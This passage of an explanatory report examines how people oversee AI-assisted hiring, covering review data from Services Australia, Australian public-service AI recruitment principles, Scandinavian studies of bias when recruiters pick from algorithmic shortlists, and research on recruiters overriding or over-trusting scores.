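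Outsiders could not easily check either side's claims. Services Australia gave the same inquiry a list of its AI systems, which included tools for reading forms, handling calls and answering customers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*. The list contains no recruitment tools, possibly because contractors supply them.

### What the rules now ask of people

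In November 2022, Waugh's office published the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* for all agencies. It includes a survey in which 15 of 66 agencies (23%) said they had used such tools in the previous 12 months. Most of the agencies that had given up AI tools said the main reason was that the tools did not work as intended. This is unusually direct evidence of why employers stop using these tools, but the Commissioner did not report how many agencies had given them up, and it was probably only a few.

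The guidance advises agencies to avoid rejecting anyone on the result of a single AI-assisted assessment, and to have people review the software's choices at different stages. It warns them about automation bias. It also recommends running a new tool alongside the old method at first, which would have given Services Australia a chance to find the problem before it promoted anyone.

By August 2024 Services Australia had put people back into parts of the process, as it explained in an internal paper, *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (2024). Under its plan for two tools, candidates would record video interviews on CriteriaCorp's platform, and panels of staff would judge them. Vervoe's software would score skills tests, but staff would write the questions, mark completed tests to train the software to recognise good, medium and poor answers, and then check a selection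 of its scores. The agency would not rely on any tool as the only assessment.

In this hybrid practice, people do most of their work before and after the scoring. The software may still give a candidate a low mark without anyone reading the test. The paper suggests that staff might check 20 of the highest-rated answers, 20 of the lowest and some in between. Software is least likely to be wrong about the highest and lowest answers, and the errors that change a decision are near the threshold. In a data-ethics questionnaire about the same tools, Services Australia (2025) described a random sample instead, and stated that candidates who wanted to be considered could not opt out of the assessment.

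In April 2026 the Australian Public Service Commission, the service's central personnel body, issued *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment*, which set rules for every agency. AI must not make the final decision, which belongs to the selection panel and the official who approves the panel's choice. If AI helps with shortlisting, the panel must moderate the results or review a random sample large enough to show that the panel agrees with the software. Agencies must tell candidates how they use AI, audit the tools, and take responsibility for any tools their contractors use.

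The size of the sample matters a great deal. Suppose software rejects 5,000 people, 250 of them (5%) wrongly. The chance that a random sample of the rejected contains none of the 250 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for a sample of 20, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 for a sample of 100.

A panel that reads 100 files will almost certainly find a mistake, if it can recognise one. But it will find only about five, and the other 245 or so wrongly rejected applicants will stay rejected unless the agency assesses everyone again. The principles therefore require people to check the tool, but not to consider every applicant.

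The Commission also suggests that agencies start with small tasks, such as having AI take interview notes or write the first draft of the selection report. Even drafting the report carries a risk, because reviewers look to it for the panel's reasons. If the panel signs the draft with few changes, the report will record the software's assessment of the candidates, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the panel shared it.

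### Reviews since then

Committees still overturn promotions at a higher rate at Services Australia than elsewhere, based on the 2024–25 figures for each agency in the Merit Protection Commissioner's annual report (2025).

| Promotions under review | Reviewed | Overturned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's December 2020 round, 2021–22 | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| All others, 2021–22 | 154 | 1 | 0.6% |
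| Services Australia, 2024–25 | 155 | 9 | 5.8% |
| All other agencies, 2024–25 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* reports that committees overturned 11 of 355 promotion decisions in 2024–25, or 3%, and takes this as a sign that agencies generally apply merit consistently. That average does not show the gap between Services Australia and other agencies. Like Services Australia, the tax office promotes people from large pools, but committees overturned only one of its 180 decisions. Services Australia's rate was lower than in the 2020 round, but with numbers this small the fall could easily be chance. The Commissioner did not report which of the 2024–25 decisions involved AI, so the gap may have a cause other than AI.

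The kind of review that exposed the 2020 round is being phased out. For jobs advertised since 1 April 2025, the Commissioner reviews whether the whole selection process was based on merit, and can start a review without an application. For jobs advertised earlier, the old committees continue until the end of 2026. The union, the CPSU, welcomed the change because, it said, the old system required applicants to prove that they were better than the winner.

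The new powers could help people the old review never reached, including outsiders whom software rejected. They may also make some errors harder to find. In 2021 nobody had to suspect the process to discover its errors, because the committees kept finding applicants who were better than the people promoted. A reviewer who examines the process without comparing any candidates could approve one that looks sound on paper but picks the wrong people. Reviewers may also receive few applications that would prompt them to look. The Merit Protection Commissioner received 34 applications for promotion reviews between July and September 2026, compared with 343 in the whole of 2024–25.

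## Who is chosen when people pick from a machine's list: a Swedish retailer and a Danish job site

Eleven overturned promotions can show that a selection process picked the wrong people, but they are too few to show whether it favoured one group over another. Two Scandinavian studies measured this with many more records, in workplaces where software drew up a list and people chose from it. At a Swedish food retailer, managers passed over many applicants with non-European-sounding names. At a Danish job site, recruiters contacted a higher proportion of women than the software alone would have.

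### A fair list at a food retailer

For *After the algorithms* (2024), Bursell and Roumbanis studied one of Sweden's largest food retail companies as it switched from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. They compared the results of the two methods using two large datasets of employment records and job applications. The company already had a diverse staff and wanted to improve the mix further. Most of the jobs were at checkouts and in warehouses.

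Moa Bursell, a sociologist at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, described the new process in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each applicant met the requirements and listed those who qualified. Managers then chose whom to interview from this list. In the traditional process, they had controlled every step.

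Applicants with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests than other applicants, and they appeared on the list in proportion to their share of the applicants. Managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them, but invited women in proportion to their share of the list. Bursell found more diversity when managers controlled the whole process than when they chose from the list.

Invented numbers make the pattern easier to follow. Suppose 200 people apply and there is time for 20 interviews.

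| | Applicants | On the list | Interviewed from the list | Interviewed in the traditional process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European-sounding names | 60 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Other names | 140 | 35 | 17 | 15 |
| Share with non-European-sounding names | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |

The algorithm lists a quarter of each group, so its selection rates are equal. Managers then interview 3 of the 15 people listed from the first group (20%) and 17 of the 35 from the second (49%), a ratio of about 0.41. Without the list, the same managers interview 5 of 60 people in the first group and 15 of 140 in the second, a ratio of 0.78. In this example, the software and managers together produce a much larger gap between the groups than either does alone.

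Bursell and Roumbanis call this an unintended human–algorithmic interaction effect, and conclude that it was the main reason diversity fell, rather than a biased algorithm. An employer that audited only the algorithm would have missed the effect, because there was nothing wrong with the list it produced.

However, the list was fair only to the people who applied. If the tests put some people off applying, comparing the list with the applicants would not show this. Bursell also warns that older people may do worse on online tests because they have weaker online skills, which may not matter for checkout work.

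### Judging people the software has already judged

Bursell and Roumbanis use the term meta-algorithmic judgement for the judgement a recruiter makes about candidates an algorithm has already assessed. A manager with 200 unsorted applications has to work out who could do the job. If she instead receives a list of 50 people whom software has assessed as qualified, she has to decide how far to trust that assessment and choose between them on some other ground.

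The manager who interviews 20 of the 50 candidates has not overridden the software, because it found all 50 qualified. An employer that counted overrides would find none, even though she decided who got an interview. Automation bias doesn't describe her choice either, because she can accept the whole list and still favour some of the people on it.

For *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection* (2025), Roumbanis interviewed 24 expert recruiters about the future of AI in recruitment. All thought the main reasons for using AI were human bias and the inefficiency of traditional recruitment. Most thought AI would never fully replace human judgement, though a few expected it to take over the whole process soon.

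The majority's two opinions are hard to reconcile. If people are biased, letting them make the final choice leaves their bias in the most important step, as seems to have happened at the retailer. The recruiters may still be right that software cannot make some judgements, but they have an obvious interest in thinking so, and Roumbanis asked what they expected rather than observing their decisions.

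### Why managers may have passed over qualified people

Prejudice is the obvious explanation, and there is good evidence of it in Swedish hiring. The Local's *Men with foreign names hit hardest by hiring bias in Sweden* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bursell and Magnus Bygren sent more than 7,000 fictional applications for 15 types of jobs, using Arabic names, names from the former Yugoslavia or typical Swedish names. Surnames made no difference to response rates in sectors that already employed many foreign-born people, such as cleaning and driving. From that result, one would have expected a retailer with a diverse staff to discriminate less than most employers.

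The experiment also suggests caution about the retailer's good result for women. Men with foreign names fared worst in the experiment, so the retailer's figure for all women doesn't show how managers treated women with foreign names, or whether most of the people they passed over were men.

Prejudice could explain why managers rejected people on the list, but not why the traditional process was more diverse, since prejudice would have affected that process too. Something about having a list must have changed the result, unless the two processes covered different shops, jobs or applicants.

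The list may have made qualifications matter less. A manager reading a full application might disregard an unfamiliar name because the applicant had three years' experience on a till. Once software has rated everyone on the list as qualified, she might give that experience less weight and rely more on her impression of who would fit in. She might also assume that the software had ensured fairness, and stop trying to be fair herself.

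Bursell suggests that managers may create diversity in their own way in the traditional process, even if it isn't the most meritocratic. For example, a shop manager might hire a reliable employee's cousin, or someone who came in to ask for work. In a shop with many immigrant staff, hiring this way would bring in more immigrants, and a central list would end this practice.

The company's records show that the algorithm did not remove people with non-European-sounding names. Those applicants also scored as well as the rest, which counts against the idea that managers simply took the highest scorers. The records could be used to test whether the list made qualifications matter less, because test results would then have had little influence on who got an interview. But the records contain nothing about what managers were thinking, and Bursell said the study looked only at numbers and could not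 identify the managers' reasons.

Another possible reason is that managers wanted fluent Swedish for jobs serving customers and the tests didn't measure it. Comparing checkout and warehouse jobs would partly test this, since warehouse workers talk to fewer customers. But this explanation has the same weakness as the one based on prejudice, because managers would presumably have wanted fluent Swedish in the traditional process too.

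### How an unprejudiced manager can undo a balanced list

A manager can also hire a less balanced group than the one on the list without treating men and women differently. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analyses employers that shortlist equal numbers of men and women although more men apply. In its model, an algorithm scores the applicants, and a manager then hires the people she rates highest from the shortlist, using the same standard for both sexes.

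Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and the two groups are equally good. The algorithm shortlists the best ten of each, so it takes the top 14% of the men and the top 33% of the women. If the manager's ratings agree perfectly with the algorithm's, the five people she hires will be the best five of the original 100. On average

5 × 0.30 = 1.5

of them will be women, exactly as if the employer had never balanced the list. If her ratings have nothing to do with the algorithm's, the lower cut-off for women doesn't matter to her, and on average 2.5 of the five will be women. Real managers fall somewhere between the two, and the more closely they agree with the algorithm, the less the balanced list achieves.

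The model also predicts that hires will be worse when the two agree more closely, if each is as accurate as before. This supports the managers at MultiCo who looked for qualities the games did not measure.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore propose an algorithm that picks out candidates whom the manager would tend to overlook but who could still compete by her standards. In simulations using data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms, the algorithm raised the share of women among hires substantially more than other fairness rules did, with little loss of quality. However, the managers in the data never saw these lists and might have reacted differently.

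The retailer's result must have a different cause, because the two groups appeared on its list in proportion to their share of applicants and had similar test results. Another part of the model might explain it. It predicts that fewer women will get jobs if the algorithm's scores are a poorer guide to the manager's opinion of women than of men, and the same reasoning applies to any two groups.

Suppose the retailer's tests correlate at 0.6 with managers' opinions of applicants with Swedish names, but at only 0.2 for applicants with non-European-sounding names. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of each group scores about 1.27 standard deviations above average. Managers would then rate the listed applicants above average by

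0.6 × 1.27 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations in one group, and 0.2 × 1.27 ≈ 0.25 in the other.

The managers would invite far more of the first group from the list, even if they rated the two groups equally across all applicants. Without the list, they would invite both groups in proportion. So the model can produce the retailer's pattern, including the better result from the traditional process, without any change in the managers.

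This explanation is speculative. To test it, the retailer could ask managers to rate a random sample of applicants without seeing their test results, then compare how closely the ratings match the results in each group. If they match equally well, the explanation is wrong. a weaker match for people with non-European-sounding names could still be due to prejudice, since a manager who dislikes a name may pay less attention to the rest of the file.

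### How Jobindex's recruiters use recommendations

Recruiters at Jobindex choose from people who have not applied for the job. When an employer has a vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts between 15 and 25 people to suggest the job. Since 2023, she has first seen a list of the 100 CVs with the highest matching scores. She can choose from the list, search for more people, or ignore the list and only search. The search results hide each person's name, photo, date of birth and gender.

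Recruiters put considerable effort into searching. *From Queries to Candidates* (2025) analysed nearly 18,000 search tasks at one of Scandinavia's largest job portals and found that recruiters usually made several queries, in sessions that could last hours. They spent more time on each query as they went on, and the way they reworded their searches suggested that they were learning about the task.

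NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises an earlier study in which Kaya and Bogers followed Jobindex's recommendation system for 17 months and 41,390 jobs. Ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI limited recruiters' use of the system at first. Over time, the combination of recruiters and recommendations showed "considerable promise" across many kinds of jobs and recruiters.

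For their 2026 study of gender bias, Kaya and Bogers used records of 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs, or 63%. On average they saw about 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people.

### Women's chances with recruiters, the algorithm and both

Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women got through by the rate for men, as in a four-fifths calculation. Many CVs did not state a gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. The trends were the same when they used only people who had stated their gender.

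| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, top of the list | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiter with the list, everyone contacted | 0.854 |
| Recruiter with the list, people contacted from it | 0.791 |
| Recruiter with the list, people found in later searches | 0.876 |

The first row is hypothetical, because Jobindex never let the algorithm contact people by itself. For each job, Kaya and Bogers took as many people from the top of the list as the recruiter had contacted. The algorithm alone would have failed the four-fifths rule, while recruiters narrowly passed without the list and did slightly better with it. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned its bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos.

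They conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together are "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm's list is good. In jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.659 for all 100 recommendations and 0.791 for the people they contacted from it. A woman on the list was therefore about

0.791 ÷ 0.659 ≈ 1.20

times as likely as a man on the list to hear from the recruiter.

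It is less clear that the list improved on what recruiters did without it. The paper reports a difference of 0.063 in its text, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). More importantly, recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry, so the jobs with and without the list may have differed from the start.

The algorithm's own recommendations suggest that they did. It made a list for every job, whether or not anyone looked at it. The average ratio for all these lists was 0.642, against 0.659 for the ones recruiters used. Since they used 63% of the lists, the ratio for those they skipped must have been roughly

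(0.642 − 0.63 × 0.659) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.61.

This means the lists were already about 0.05 better for women in the jobs where recruiters later used them. The same calculation for the top of the list gives a difference of about 0.03. These differences are about as large as the 0.041 improvement that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining recruiters with the algorithm, so the choice of jobs might account for most or all of that improvement.

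Recruiters also seem to have chosen whom to contact in much the same way with or without the list. Dividing the ratio for the people they contacted by the ratio for the people they saw gives 1.18 for recruiters working alone, 1.22 for choices from the list, and 1.16 for searches after using the list. Searches after using the list ended with a better ratio because they turned up more women to begin with. The list may have given recruiters ideas for better searches, or any search for these jobs might have found more women.

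Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list for a random half of jobs. Until it does, the study is stronger evidence for having a recruiter check the algorithm's recommendations than for giving recruiters an algorithm.

### Why recruiters may have contacted more women

When recruiters worked alone, women's ratio rose from 0.687 among the people they saw in search results to 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more careful consideration leads to fairer choices, and suggest that recruiters may be aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse selection.

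Recruiters would find it difficult to choose more women deliberately when the search results hide names and gender, though a CV can give clues, such as membership of a women's network. They could also end up with a higher proportion of women without thinking about gender, if keyword searches return many weak matches, mostly men, and the recruiters discard them.

The ratios compare women and men in the whole database, so they also depend on which jobs employers advertised. If half the vacancies are for electricians, recruiters will contact more men however fairly they choose. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared people within 87 job categories, and women still had the lower rate in 85% of them. In the electrician category, women's rate was 0.59 times men's. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, it was 0.73 times men's. In executive management, where men had 75% of the CVs, it was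 1.39 times men's.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be trying to compensate for an imbalance between the sexes. That might explain the results in childcare and executive management, but recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories. A category is also only a rough guide to qualifications, since construction, for example, may include both bricklayers and accountants.

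The ratio improved over the 27 months in jobs where recruiters used the list, and Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the recommendations also improved in those jobs. Jobindex never retrained the algorithm during the study, so recruiters' learning could not have changed its scores. A change in the database or in the mix of jobs is a more likely cause of at least part of the trend.

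Contacting more women did not seem to produce worse matches. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of candidates who responded positively (correlation 0.067). This test is limited because most people did not respond and Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired. An employer could still have chosen only men from a balanced set of candidates.

### Comparing the two

When people can choose only from a list, one group's overall chance of being chosen relative to another's is its relative chance of being listed multiplied by its relative chance of being picked from the list. At Jobindex, these ratios were 0.659 for the list and 1.20 for recruiters' choices, giving 0.79 overall. The recruiters favoured the group that the algorithm had disfavoured, which offset part of its bias. At the retailer, the list had a ratio of about 1, so a preference for either group among managers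 could only make the outcome less even. A human reviewer has more opportunity to make the outcome fairer when the list is uneven, as with the pymetrics recommendations that showed racial disparities.

The two studies also measured different characteristics, with only gender in common. The retailer's managers were neutral on gender, while Jobindex's recruiters leaned towards women. Kaya and Bogers did not measure ethnicity, but they cite research on another recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contact messages than other citizens. Jobindex's recruiters might treat candidates with foreign names as the Swedish managers did if they could see the names.

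The task may matter as much as the group. A shop manager chooses people she will work with every day, while a Jobindex recruiter suggests a job to strangers and passes any who are interested to a client. Contacting one more person takes the recruiter little effort, but each interview leaves a manager less time for other candidates. Jobindex's recruiters could also look beyond the list, and women made up a larger share of the people they found that way than of those they chose from the list.

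Restworld, an Italian job-matching platform for the hospitality industry, fills jobs closer to the retailer's, but its results differ. A seminar abstract published by LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, describes more than 250,000 applications from a period when the platform moved from human shortlisting to hybrid and AI-driven methods. Human reviewers were less likely to shortlist migrants than natives with similar experience and jobs, and the gap varied widely between reviewers. At Jobindex, by contrast, differences between recruiters accounted for 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio.

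Restworld's reviewers gave more weight than the AI to how a CV looked and to signs that the applicant was a native speaker. The AI gave more weight to experience, job stability and results from a pre-assessment. After the AI was introduced, the shortlists grew, and both natives and migrants were more likely to get interviews and jobs. The gap between them may not have narrowed, however. If the hiring rate rose from 5% to 6% for natives and from 3% to 3.6% for migrants, migrants would still be 60% as likely as natives to be hired. But longer shortlists may have helped migrants in a way the retailer's list could not, because reviewers with more places to fill have less need to choose between two qualified people.

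In laboratory experiments on recruiters, researchers can vary the list and the candidates' names separately, but the participants do not have to work with the people they choose. Bursell is now leading a study that is closer to a real test. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, a large Swedish municipality will use an AI interview robot for a year, and researchers will compare its evaluations with those of the municipality's recruiters for the same jobseekers. The researchers will also observe the municipality's staff at work, which may reveal reasons missing from the retailer's records. The project runs until 2027.

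## Recruiters who override the score and recruiters who follow it

A recruiter who always follows the score is exactly as accurate as the software. One who sometimes overrides it is more accurate only if she is right more often than the software about the candidates they disagree on. Adding a person to the process therefore doesn't make it more accurate by itself. Researchers have found recruiters both overriding the score too often and checking it too little.

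### Exceptions to a job test at 15 firms

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work (the exact job is confidential). Applicants completed a vendor's online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations at work, and the vendor's algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

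The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average stay by just over 25% and raised the share of people who lasted a year by 7.5 percentage points. Managers made the hiring decisions both before and after the test was introduced, so this is good evidence that a score helps recruiters.

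Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions to find out whether managers improved on the score. They grouped the applicants under consideration by manager, location and month, and counted an exception each time the manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour rating. They divided each group's total by the maximum number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs.

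Suppose 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires two greens and two yellows. Each yellow got a job ahead of the eight remaining greens, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 exceptions. If she had hired the four reds, each would have got a job ahead of 16 people with better colours, which makes 4 × 16 = 64. Her exception rate is

16 ÷ 64 = 25%.

The average exception rate in the study was 22%, and these managers would have done better to follow the test more often. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed for 6 to 7% less time. This held among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where managers made more exceptions. By the study's estimates, it lengthened the average stay by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only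 9% at one a standard deviation above average.

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this counts against the managers' judgement. In the model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight she gives it, from 0 to 1. The b could be a prejudice or an honest mistake, such as too much confidence in her own interview. A manager with k = 0 makes an exception only when she knows something that the test missed. If all managers were like that, those who made more exceptions would get better hires, and the firms' records show the opposite.

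This does not make every exception a mistake. Some managers may have had both useful knowledge and bad habits, and a firm that banned exceptions would lose that knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Frankel, in which a firm can sometimes do best by capping how many exceptions a manager may make.

### What the managers could say in their defence

Some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only because every green applicant had turned down the job. Hoffman and colleagues knew who was hired but not who received an offer, so these hires would appear to be overrides of the test. They repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

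Managers may also have overridden the score because they could see that the green applicants in a particular month were weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Greens who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow hires, though this estimate is imprecise. Among applicants who had lost out to a red one, greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the red hires and yellows 12% longer. This is the most direct evidence in the study, because it compares the applicants managers preferred with those they passed over. Applicants who still wanted the job a month or more later may have been unusually keen, but the researchers found no link between the delay and how workers turned out.

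The managers may also have wanted something other than a long stay. A fast worker who leaves after four months could be worth more than a slow one who stays for eight. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, at six firms. Managers who made more exceptions hired slightly less productive people, if anything. A one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions went with 0.11 fewer units an hour, compared with an average of 8.4, and the gap could easily be chance. So managers did not seem to be giving up length of stay to get faster workers. They could still have been hiring people who were more polite to callers or made fewer errors, which neither length of stay nor output per hour would show.

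The best argument for discretion is probably that other jobs differ from the ones in this study. These employees worked alone on one repetitive task, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on more skilled work, including the review of scientific proposals, in which human judgement added information that the measurable facts lacked. MultiCo's sales manager, who wanted to hire an intern he had watched at work, knew far more about his candidate than a recruiter learns from an interview.

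### Formula against expert judgement

Psychologists had compared experts with formulas long before employers bought hiring algorithms. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. In each, an expert and a formula made predictions about the same kind of people from test results, interviews, exercises and similar information. The expert had all the information the formula used, and in many cases more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened later.

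| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On the first row, Kuncel and colleagues conclude that a formula improves the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. That may be too high. Weighting the paper's nine job-performance samples by size gives an average of 0.28 for experts, as published, but only 0.38 for formulas, which would make the improvement about a third. The samples also vary widely. One with 35 people gave 0.78 for the formula and 0.35 for the experts, while one with 208 people gave 0.39 and 0.37.

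A formula also tends to predict more accurately in the group that researchers used to set its weights than in a new one. With the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes. Even then the experts did not do better than the formula, and the formula had the higher correlation in all nine job-performance samples. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size.

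Experts seem to predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may let a good interview outweigh a poor test for one candidate and do the reverse for the next, without a good reason. Researchers can estimate the average weight an expert gives to each piece of information and put those weights into a formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite evidence that this formula predicts better than the expert does, so her departures from her usual weights must do more harm than good on average. They also cite research which found that experts' insights beyond a simple formula added little or nothing to the prediction.

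Kuncel and colleagues know of no evidence for the argument, often made in defence of experts, that a person can adapt when a job changes but a formula can't. They say a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless something that used to predict success begins to predict failure, and that an expert who notices a change can alter the weights, which would then apply to everybody. An employer with too few staff to estimate weights can take them from published research or from the average opinion of several experts.

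A better reply is that the formulas relied on people, since many of them included ratings from interviewers and assessors. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. That suggests a different division of work from the usual hybrid practice, in which software gives a score and a person weighs it against everything else at the end. MultiCo's recruiters and junior managers already rated candidates on standard forms. HR could have combined those ratings with the match score by a fixed rule, so that assessors contributed what they saw without having to decide how much it should count.

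The studies do not show that all hiring software beats all recruiters. Most date from the 1940s to the 1990s, and their formulas combined a few tests and ratings that people had chosen because they seemed relevant to the job. A match score that a vendor derives from games played by 40 top performers may not be as good. The studies also did not test recruiters who see the formula's result and override it only occasionally.

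### Fit, polish and gut instinct

Recruiters' accounts help explain why their exceptions might go wrong. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 US recruiters who used AI tools to find candidates for jobs with many applicants. Most used LinkedIn Recruiter, which searches and ranks profiles. The recruiters started with the stated requirements, such as a degree or years of experience, and then departed from the software's recommendations based on what they knew about the employer.

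Some of that knowledge concerned what the hiring manager wanted but would not put in writing. A recruiter for a wealth management firm said a manager had hinted that he should find only Asian candidates for posts in Asia. Other recruiters judged "polish" or "maturity" from profile photographs, or guessed age from graduation years. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's profile had a banner supporting Black Lives Matter.

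She may well have been right that the firm would turn that candidate down. Recruiters like her have a lot of private information, but it is about the client's tastes (b in Hoffman's model) rather than the candidate's ability. An employer that judged its recruiters by how many of their candidates passed the interview would find that such overrides worked.

Six of the 42 recruiters kept strictly to the listed requirements, some because their managers insisted and others because they knew too little about the employer to do anything else. One of them, who worked for a staffing agency, said he did not know much about the firm he was recruiting for.

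Recruiters may be relying more on impressions as applicants use AI to write their applications. Several of the 22 recruiting professionals interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* in late 2025 no longer trusted a résumé that matched the job too well, and relied instead on "gut instinct" or a "vibe check". One admitted that this left "so much room for bias". Their distrust of the résumés is reasonable, but a work sample is much better evidence than a feeling about someone's manner. The study also describes a case in which using software helped counter a prejudice. A chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant's test work was good.

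### Better software and less attentive recruiters

The opposite failing is to accept whatever the software recommends. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to an account by Ethan Mollick that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so each applicant had a real mathematics score that the recruiters could not see.

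In one experiment, recruiters with higher-quality AI did worse than recruiters with lower-quality AI. According to an account in Big Think, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the poorer AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

This result is surprising, because copying a better adviser should make someone right more often. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one algorithm is right about 75 résumés in 100, and an alert recruiter corrects 15 of its 25 errors without adding any of her own, so together they get 90 right. A second algorithm is right about 85, but the recruiter who uses it stops checking, so they get 85 right, five fewer than with the less accurate algorithm.

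The effect has limits. With the same numbers, the alert recruiter has to correct more than 10 of the first algorithm's errors to be more accurate than someone who follows the second without checking, and real recruiters would also add some errors. If the second algorithm were right about 95 résumés in 100, its user could check nothing and still be more accurate than her. As models improve, inattention may therefore reduce accuracy less on ordinary cases. It would still do harm where the software makes the same mistake about a whole group, since nobody would be looking for it.

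A 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington examined that danger by giving people biased recommendations about candidates. *Resume-ing Control* notes that the recommendations influenced the participants, but none of them were HR professionals, and they judged isolated recommendations rather than running a whole recruitment. Professionals might resist more. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But the professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment seem to have followed good AI readily.

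The many exceptions in Hoffman's study arose in a different situation. The managers at the 15 firms had résumés and interviews to weigh against a colour rating, and could choose people they liked. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to use an application to guess the mathematics score of someone they would never meet. People probably defer to software when they have no opinion of their own and override it when they have a strong one, largely regardless of whether the software is right.

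### Feeling in control

Most of the professionals interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could move the 15% it approved to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. Another saw no need to double-check whom her tool had filtered out. Both would be responsible for a bad result, but neither had evaluated the applicants the software turned away.

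Software can also shape a decision before there are any applicants. A director of recruitment said his firm did not use AI to make any real hiring decisions. But he also described how Google's Gemini turned a conversation with the hiring manager into themes, interview questions and a scoring rubric, which needed little further work. His team once used such a rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong. They had not asked candidates about it, and the resulting rankings were wrong. *Resume-ing Control* calls generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason. A recruiter can't override the software in the usual sense here, because it has supplied the criteria she uses to judge every candidate rather than a recommendation about any of them.

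Many participants had not chosen to work like this. Managers had told some to use more AI, and others feared falling behind colleagues who did. A recruiter in her first years of work was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another, who used it to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, said she was just reading from a prompter. Such a recruiter would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, so she could not catch the software's mistakes even if she checked every case.

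These interviews can't show how common these practices are. The researchers looked for people who already used generative AI in hiring, and wrote to 560 of them to find 19 participants. The interviews also relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. But people are more likely to exaggerate their control over their work than their carelessness, so the admissions of carelessness are fairly convincing.

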